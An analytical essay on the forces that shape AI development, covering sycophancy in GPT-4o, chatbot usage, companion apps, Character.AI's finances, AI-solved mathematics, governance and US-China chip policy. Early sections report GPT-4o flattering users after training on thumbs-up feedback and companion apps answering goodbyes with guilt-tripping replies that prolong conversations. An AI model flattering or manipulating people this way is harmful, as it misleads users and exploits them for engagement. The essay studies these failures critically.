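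The update combined several changes, including better use of what the model remembered about each user and a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believed that the thumbs data had probably increased the flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish a test that removed only the thumbs data.

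Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic tests of the model's behaviour. The results were generally good, but none of the tests measured flattery. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the managers went with the users' ratings.

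By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had realised this was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

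OpenAI's measurements were probably accurate, and people in the trial did like the answers, at least when they read them. But liking an answer is different from wanting an adviser who always agrees, and the buttons recorded only whether people liked the answer. OpenAI has since promised to block a release on its testers' judgement, even when users' ratings look good. This makes another flattering model less likely, but also gives the company more say over what users get.

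Many users objected again, for nearly the opposite reason, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI had already reversed the April update to GPT-4o. Some users had built their work around the older model, and others had come to think of it as a friend. Within days OpenAI gave it back to paying subscribers. It finally withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

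That percentage is a poor guide to how many people wanted the model, because people with free accounts had not been able to choose it since August. If the figure refers to everyone who used ChatGPT, it still amounts to several hundred thousand people a day. Under consumer sovereignty, a rival should have been willing to serve them, but no rival could sell them GPT-4o because OpenAI had never released the model's weights. These users could only buy something similar elsewhere, which gave them less power than Hutt's comparison with voting suggests.

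### What people use chatbots for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of them OpenAI economists, provides a detailed count of ChatGPT use. Software classified a large sample of messages from personal accounts, and no researcher read them. Practical guidance, looking for information and help with writing made up nearly 80% of use. Computer programming made up 4.2% of messages, relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, and games and role play 0.4%. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. The data leave out business accounts and end in mid-2025.

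Measured by messages, then, people mostly wanted an adviser and a writing assistant, whereas revenue points developers towards coding agents.

The number of messages is only a rough guide to how much a use matters to people. Somebody may ask for forty dinner recipes and one explanation of a cancer diagnosis, and care more about the explanation. With some 700 million weekly users at the time, even 1.9% of messages meant hundreds of millions a week about people's private lives.

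### Advertising and companions

How a company charges affects what kind of use it wants. Each answer uses a little computing power, so a subscriber who pays $20 a month and rarely uses the chatbot is very profitable, while one who talks to it all day may cost the company more than $20. If the company sells advertising, every extra exchange is another chance to show an ad, so it has a reason to lengthen conversations even when a short answer would have been enough.

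OpenAI acknowledged the risk when it announced its advertising trial in January 2026. It promised to keep advertisements separate from answers, not to let them influence answers, and not to design ChatGPT to maximise the time people spend on it. Outsiders can check the first promise by looking at the screen, but the other two are much harder to check, since a small change in the reward signals could make conversations longer without any visible rule requiring it.

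Companion apps, which offer conversation with an invented character, depend on long conversations more than any other AI product. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps and found that roughly two in five drew a manipulative reply, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint at something the user was about to miss. In experiments with American adults, such replies increased conversation after the goodbye by up to fourteen times. People kept talking out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, so a company would have been wrong to take the longer conversations as a sign of satisfaction.

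Character.AI was one of the largest AI companion companies, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites figures from the chief executive's court declaration, as reported by the news site 404 Media. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing. Its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, and subscriptions brought in at most $2.8 million of that. It switched to cheaper chips, adapted other developers' open models instead of training its own, and cut staff. It added advertisements in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, but in August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

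One could see Character.ai's failure partly as consumer sovereignty at work, since many people enjoyed the product but did not value it enough to cover its cost. The company's own announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), also blamed legal and regulatory trouble, as well as operations. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that several families had sued the company, saying that their teenage children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using the platform. Under this pressure, the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, a change that user ratings would not have led it to make.

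Losses do not always end a company, either. The 404 Media reporter Jason Koebler argued that many AI companies have similar costs, but that OpenAI and Anthropic could keep raising money, while Google and Meta could pay for AI with their advertising revenue. If users won't pay for a product, whether it closes therefore depends on how long investors will wait. Character.AI wrote in *An Update on Character.ai* that it hoped to find a buyer to keep the platform running, and that it would otherwise close it.

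### Products that people use and wish away

Ratings, messages and payments are poor measures of what a person wants. Even a perfect measure of what each person would buy can fail to show what those people would choose as a group.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on this with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked students who used TikTok or Instagram how much money they would need to give up the app for four weeks while everybody else kept it. They then asked how much students would need if all the other participants at their university were asked to give it up too. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or would need to receive, for every participant at the university to give it up together. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would later draw an amount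 at random and could hold them to what they had said.

| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

The average student who quits TikTok while everyone else stays loses $55 worth of benefit, so each student stays to avoid being the only one without the app. Yet if everyone quit, the average student would be $24 better off than if everyone stayed. In an app store, a student can only choose between staying and quitting alone, so downloads cannot show that students would prefer everyone to quit.

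Economists normally measure a product's benefit by how much its users would need to be paid to give it up. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that this measure takes everyone else's use as given. It put the value of TikTok and Instagram well above zero, but the value of both fell below zero once the researchers counted the effect on non-users. Students who did not use TikTok were especially keen to get rid of it, and 83% of them would have paid something to have it shut down on their campus.

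The results for Instagram are less clear than the averages suggest, since only 46% of its users would have paid for a shutdown. For TikTok the figure was 60%, but only 33% of users said yes when the researchers asked them directly whether they would prefer a world without it. Four weeks without TikTok during a term may appeal to people who would not want to lose it for good. A campus is also a small part of most students' social lives online. The comparison with a maps app supports the main finding. Only 5% of respondents wanted a world without that app, so students were not simply hostile to apps.

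The experiment cannot show that AI is a trap of this kind. Much of a chatbot's benefit does not depend on who else has one. Someone who uses Claude to understand a lease benefits whether or not the neighbours use it, and the neighbours are no worse off. In that respect a chatbot is more like the maps app than TikTok. But AI can hurt people who don't use it when they compete with people who do, for example for grades or jobs.

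In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, tested the case of grades. They asked American, British and Canadian parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, to help with schoolwork. Parents named a price for each of four scenarios, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers used AI. In the main experiment, the average price was more than 60% higher when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did.

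Half of the parents in that experiment also read that high-school students who had used AI for a term scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when they later worked without it. This made them more pessimistic about AI's effect on their children. It hardly changed what they would pay, but it made them more likely to prefer that no student could use AI (57%, against 44% of parents who had read only about its benefits).

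Hayek argued that people who follow others are often learning from their experience, and that critics exaggerate how much of this imitation is keeping up with the neighbours. If parents are learning in this way, they should think better of AI when they hear that more teenagers use it. In a further experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues told some parents that 40% of teenagers used AI and others that 80% did. The two groups rated the quality of AI about equally and were about equally likely to support a ban. The experiment had fewer than 700 parents, so it could have missed a small effect, but learning does not seem to explain most of the extra money.

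Unlike the question about the subscription, the question about a ban involved no money, so some parents may have endorsed a ban they would resent in practice. Without the warning about reasoning skills, most parents did not want a ban. The researchers expect firms to feel the same pressure when their rivals adopt AI, but the experiments tested only parents.

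## What else inside the companies decides what gets built?

Three of the leading AI developers set out to build *general AI* before it had any customers. The term means a system that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the motto "solve intelligence". When Google bought the company in 2014, its best-known achievement was a program that taught itself to play old Atari video games.

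OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit research company, and backers pledged $1 billion. OpenAI (2015) described its goal as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and said that AI might one day match people at virtually every intellectual task. The founders named no product or customers, but they hoped the goal would appeal to the best researchers.

Anthropic is a less clear case. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, when OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, an early text model. They raised $124 million that May to build "more reliable, general AI systems" and released Claude to the public in 2023. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up the search for treatments. He says he was working on its risks by 2016, and later helped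 found Anthropic because he believed a careful leading company could move the others towards safer practices. This is a chief executive's account of himself, though an AI safety paper he co-wrote in 2016 supports the part about risk.

OpenAI's founders chose their aim first and then looked for people to fund it. By its own later account, OpenAI received only about $130 million in donations. It needed far more computing power than donors would pay for, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

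### Solving famous mathematical problems

In 2026 AI companies worked on problems that hardly any customer would pay to have solved. On 8 September OpenAI announced that a new internal model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. By 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 other open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and in October the company published 372 results. On 20 November Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers (Binder 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

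In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expected some of the ideas to become useful once mathematicians understood them.

These results cost surprisingly little. The average one took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive subscription. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had set the model about 4,000 problems. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the computing cost $400,000 to $4 million in total, which is a small sum for a company of its size. Training the model cost far more, but OpenAI also had other reasons to want a better model.

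One explanation for the effort is prestige. In *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, Howlett describes companies racing to solve the best-known problems to show off their models. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) complains of claims "amplified by industry PR". But prestige helps sell models and shares, so this explanation depends partly on expected demand. Famous proofs may also help a company recruit mathematicians, though there is little direct evidence that this was a motive.

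OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it did this work to advance knowledge, evaluate its models and develop tools for scientists. Open problems make a good test because their answers can't already be in the training data, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. About 42% of the October results came with a complete check of this kind. A company that wanted only fame would have had little reason to try 4,000 problems, so testing probably explains the scale of the work better than prestige does. OpenAI also planned to release the model, so scientists may become paying customers.

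The case is weaker evidence against the influence of demand than it first appears. OpenAI trained a general model, and the ability to reason through a long proof is also useful in work that businesses pay for. The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians on AI, objects to some of that work. The Next Web (2026) quotes its concern that companies are selling such models for warfare and mass surveillance.

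Many mathematicians opposed the whole effort. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but said that solving problems was only a proxy for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem usually brought new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn them. The medallists feared that mass-produced answers would disrupt this process and that rushed announcements would deny earlier researchers credit.

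Gowers, also a Fields medallist, opens *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) with a story that illustrates what the signatories value. At about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but in the process he discovered that if you list the squares, cubes or any higher powers and keep taking the differences between neighbours, you always end with a constant.

More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested and can do the same with machine-generated proofs. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, wrote in the other response that he saw no reason to have expected companies to share mathematicians' aims. He added that universities also reward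 people for producing papers.

Neither reply disputes that the companies decided which problems to work on and when. Another group, the Association for Human Mathematics, protested that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson reports that people widely mocked the sentence, but it is accurate about who made the decision.

The protests affected how OpenAI published its results, but the company kept solving problems. It consulted an independent advisory group before the October release. Later that month, it asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of three further discoveries, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, Calegari (2026) advised fellow mathematicians to concentrate on hiring, publishing and teaching, which they control far more than they do trillion-dollar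 companies.

### AI that does AI research

Automating AI research is a stronger case, because the company itself is the first customer. Mowshowitz found that this plan was central to Anthropic's prospectus. OpenAI has a similar plan. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of building an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system would propose a change to a model, write the code, run the experiment and use the result to decide what to try next.

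If a company spends $20 billion a year on computing for research, and an automated researcher gets the same results with 20% less computing, the company saves $4 billion a year before any outside customer pays for the system. Selling it would bring in revenue but also give rivals the same advantage, so the company might do better to keep it to itself. Outside customers matter later, when they buy the models that the research produces.

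The idea is much older than the companies. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still better machine, and so on. People now call this *recursive self-improvement*. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent it from happening in full, which would restrict something close to the core of his own company's plan. If he means it, the founders' wishes no longer fully explain the present speed of the work, and competition between companies probably explains much of the rest.

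### Methods that suit the chips

Engineers also inherit decisions that other people made for other purposes. *Path dependence* means that an early choice makes later choices in the same direction easier, even if a different start would have led to a better result. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available chips and software, whatever their other merits.

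Her main example is the neural network, the kind of program behind all of today's frontier models. Researchers had a workable way to train such networks by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow. Graphics chips, which manufacturers developed for video games, can do thousands of simple multiplications at once, and training a network consists largely of such multiplications. In 2012 Google researchers used 1,000 computers to train a network with a billion connections. A year later a group at Stanford trained one of that size on three computers with graphics chips. In this case, consumer demand for better games steered AI development.

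The chips then influenced the design of the networks. Earlier language models read a text one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the last. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the *transformer*, which processes all the words of a training text together, so it uses more of a graphics chip's capacity. Nvidia later added circuits to its chips designed to speed up transformers. A different kind of model might need less computing on chips made for it. But if it runs three times slower on Nvidia's chips, a company that has ordered hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of them is unlikely to try it at full scale.

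Developers have adopted some alternatives since Hooker wrote. The designers of Mamba, a 2023 model that reads text in sequence, made it run efficiently on graphics chips, and several developers now combine similar components with transformers. This fits Hooker's argument, since Mamba succeeded by being adapted to the chips. Nobody knows how much better the abandoned methods might have been, because nobody has built the hardware for them. Path dependence explains the choice of method better than it explains the aim of building general AI, which DeepMind's founders had seven years before the transformer existed.

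### Who holds the votes

Founders can put their aims ahead of profit only if shareholders can't remove them. At Anthropic, a majority of the board is elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees aren't allowed to directly own company stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share owned by their holding company, according to an October 2026 Fortune article. They keep this control even if they give away most of their stock, as they have pledged to do, but lose it if the number of them in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

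A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI's business and can replace them. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes with only around 13% of the shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Elon Musk also controls most of the votes at SpaceX.

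Meta shows how far such control can go. Between 2020 and 2025 its virtual-reality division lost more than $60 billion while investors complained and few people bought headsets. A chief executive whom shareholders could dismiss would probably have had to stop sooner. Advertising on Facebook and Instagram covered the losses, so Zuckerberg still depended on demand for Meta's other products.

The board of OpenAI's non-profit had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not run an AI company without staff or computers. In November 2023 it dismissed him, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors had left.

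### What employees can do

In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that AI researchers and engineers have unusual bargaining power because they are scarce and companies need them. Her clearest example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. After thousands of Google employees protested in 2018, Google let its contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The protest changed Google's conduct for several years, but other contractors took over the work, and Google dropped the promise in 2025. Reis also finds signs that resistance to military work has weakened since the protest.

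The people who left OpenAI over its direction ended up adding another competitor at the frontier when they founded Anthropic. Amodei describes a gentler form of pressure, in which he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but the mechanism is plausible because losing a good researcher is expensive.

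In 2023 employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Staff seem to have the most influence when they want the same thing as investors.

### Does talk of inevitability serve those in charge?

James O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in December 2025, takes a much harsher view of the founders' aims. He argues that executives present superhuman AI as both dangerous and inevitable because this makes them look indispensable. If it is dangerous, a few careful experts should be in charge of it, and if it is inevitable, there is no point in asking whether anyone should build it. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can’t stop us". He thinks predicting superhuman AI helps bring it about, since money and researchers go to the companies making the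 prediction rather than to work on other kinds of AI. He reads Altman's return as proof that profit mattered more than the mission, with Microsoft deciding the outcome and employees going along with it.

The founders feared AI before they had power, however. In 2011, when DeepMind was a tiny start-up, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". OpenAI's announcement warned of the damage that human-level AI could do. The founders also wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted that wording at the time, but the word "safely" has since disappeared from OpenAI's page. Some of the caution is real, although O'Sullivan suggests it is all for show. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model that fell short in its own safety tests, and presumably lost sales as a result.

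This answers the charge that the founders invented the danger to win power, but a sincere belief can still benefit the person who holds it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He already believed AI was inevitable and used that belief as a reason to start a company. O'Sullivan's argument is strong on the effect of the belief but much weaker on the motive.

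### Causes or means

Altman's letter also shows that OpenAI saw Google as a rival from the start. OpenAI's announcement does not mention China or any other state. So the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI wanted general AI because of an older scientific ambition, hopes for medicine and fear of what others might build, rather than because of customers or competition between states. Sales, investment and, later, the argument about China gave them the means to pursue it. It is less clear whether ambition came before the prospect of sales at companies that started after ChatGPT had shown that people would pay, such as Musk's xAI, founded in 2023 and now part of SpaceX.

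Spending commitments have since made it harder for founders to change their companies' aims. In 2015, OpenAI's founders could have changed course and disappointed only a few donors. Anthropic's founders still have the votes to change course, but the company would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars under computing contracts it cannot cancel.

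## How does rivalry between the United States and China change what gets built?

Governments got involved in general AI only after the founders of the leading companies had chosen their aims. Since 2022, officials in Washington and Beijing have tried many ways to influence its development, partly because they fear each other, with very uneven results.

### What Washington does

President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025 and told his agencies to plan for lasting American dominance in AI. Their AI Action Plan, published that July, listed more than 90 measures, from quicker permits for data centres to the promotion of American AI systems abroad. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes the plan as a blueprint for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny. In June 2026 Trump signed another order that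 lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models.

Cutting oversight probably did little to speed up AI development, because there was little oversight to begin with. The order that Trump revoked required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests, but they did not need anyone's permission to train or release a model.

The administration has also ordered faster environmental reviews for large data centres and offered developers land at four Department of Energy sites. These measures may help data centres open sooner, but private investors still decide whether to fund them.

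Military purchases of AI are small by the industry's standards. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Even if the Pentagon spent the full $800 million in one year, that would be about 0.1% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026.

*Export controls*, laws that restrict the sale of chips, software or know-how to other countries, have had a much larger effect. In October 2022 the US government banned sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data. It also banned sales of many machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for China that calculated about as fast as its best chip but exchanged data at less than half the rate. A year later the government banned the H800 as well, and Nvidia brought out the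 H20, which is poor at training AI models but good at running them.

Money also influences these controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in August it allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a much better chip, for a 25% share. Officials who cared only about staying ahead of China would probably not have made that trade. Nvidia wanted the sales and argued that a ban would mainly help Huawei, its Chinese competitor.

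The White House has also used export-control law against American models. It banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for about two weeks in June 2026 because officials feared users could bypass the models' cybersecurity safeguards. According to Garekar, the White House had to rely on this law because the United States has no safety law specific to AI.

### What Beijing does

China's government puts much of its effort into getting people to use AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called AI Plus to spread AI through science, industry, shops, public services and government. The plan sets targets for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets are vague, but they concern how widely AI is used rather than how capable the best model is.

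The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues this policy and adds a push for self-sufficiency. The Communist Party's proposals for the plan, published in October 2025, called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in semiconductors and other core technologies. The state had already set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. In 2025 officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip and told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. Chinese policy, as well as American law, is therefore keeping Nvidia's chips out of China.

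China's domestic chips are now good enough for some AI work. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. However, handling live traffic only requires running a finished model, which demands less of the chips than training a new one.

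On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it would ban the export of core technology from models developed using the country's most sensitive data, and from agents that serve national defence or core government work. Exporters would need a licence for most of the other technologies on the list.

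The draft would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and it would not cover anything developers have already published. The commerce ministry promised simpler licences for open-source exports. It said the controls were partly meant to stop misuse, for example of systems that write and alter malicious software on their own. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

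So far the effect on companies is mostly paperwork, because exporters must register certain transfers until the final rules arrive. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). In July Reuters reported that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such restrictions may have a larger effect, because foreigners might no longer be able to download the best Chinese models.

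### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest attempt by either state to decide how a frontier system may be used began with a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won one of the four $200 million agreements. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

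In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

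At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label for suppliers who might compromise military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

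Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to the military. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked.

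Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had become hostile in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in a military operation, which media reports in the court record identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

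Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law before her concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. She found that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it, and that the government now conceded Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had denied it a fair hearing. She also wrote that the Pentagon remains free to choose its suppliers.

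The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against military needs during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the reasoning. The 2018 law covers "any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that good intentions make no difference. Anthropic had no off switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour in each new version, and the military could not keep using old versions for ever. The majority also thought that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused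 a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at sabotage and deception, and thought a company that openly states and enforces its conditions does neither. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

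The Pentagon has largely got its way on how AI is used, because other companies accepted its terms, but not on what Anthropic builds or sells. The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, less than 1% of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. Hegseth's order to contractors was a much bigger threat, since Anthropic told the court it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Officials still wanted the company's newest work, and by April the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using its Mythos model.

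The Pentagon hardly mentions China in its stated reasons, which concern who controls a weapon or a surveillance system. The dispute is therefore better evidence of a state's power over how AI is used than of the effects of rivalry.

### How far apart the two countries are

The best Chinese model that anyone can download is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 it was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged further in cybersecurity, by six to seven months in October. The real gap may be wider, because the leading American companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

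The gap in computing is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI compared Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Chips are the bottleneck, and American controls restrict both the chips and the machines that make them, so the controls very probably account for a good part of the gap. AsiaOne also credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead.

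A three-month lag seems surprisingly short if one site has fourteen times the computing power of the other. Part of the explanation is that the two sites don't represent their countries' total computing power. Chinese companies also use many smaller data centres, rent computing abroad and own Nvidia chips that they bought before the bans. American companies, meanwhile, use much of their computing power to serve customers. Following also takes fewer resources than leading, because a follower can learn from published research which methods work and can train its own model on the answers of a better one. Some of Anthropic's rule-breaking customers may have been training models this way.

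To the extent that Chinese developers rely on copying American companies, those companies set the pace for both countries, and slower progress in the United States would slow progress in China too. Nobody knows how much Chinese developers depend on copying. Those with enough chips might do well without anyone to copy.

### What the chip limits did to Chinese models

Many people believe that US export controls on chips backfired by forcing Chinese developers to become efficient. The best evidence is DeepSeek-V3, a model released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800 chips and estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million. The model has 671 billion adjustable numbers but uses only 37 billion of them to process each word or part of a word, which saves a lot of calculation.

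The H800's weakness was slow communication between chips, and DeepSeek's engineers designed around it. They reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data, and scheduled the work so that chips calculated while they waited for data from others. They would have had much less reason to do this with unrestricted chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money.

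Chip export controls aren't needed to explain the general trend towards efficiency. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older. By those figures, DeepSeek-V3's cost was about what the trend predicted. Amodei has a stake in this argument because he supports the controls and competes with DeepSeek, but American companies also cut their costs quickly in the same period without facing a chip ban. The controls seem to have had more effect on which savings Chinese engineers looked for than on whether they looked for savings at all.

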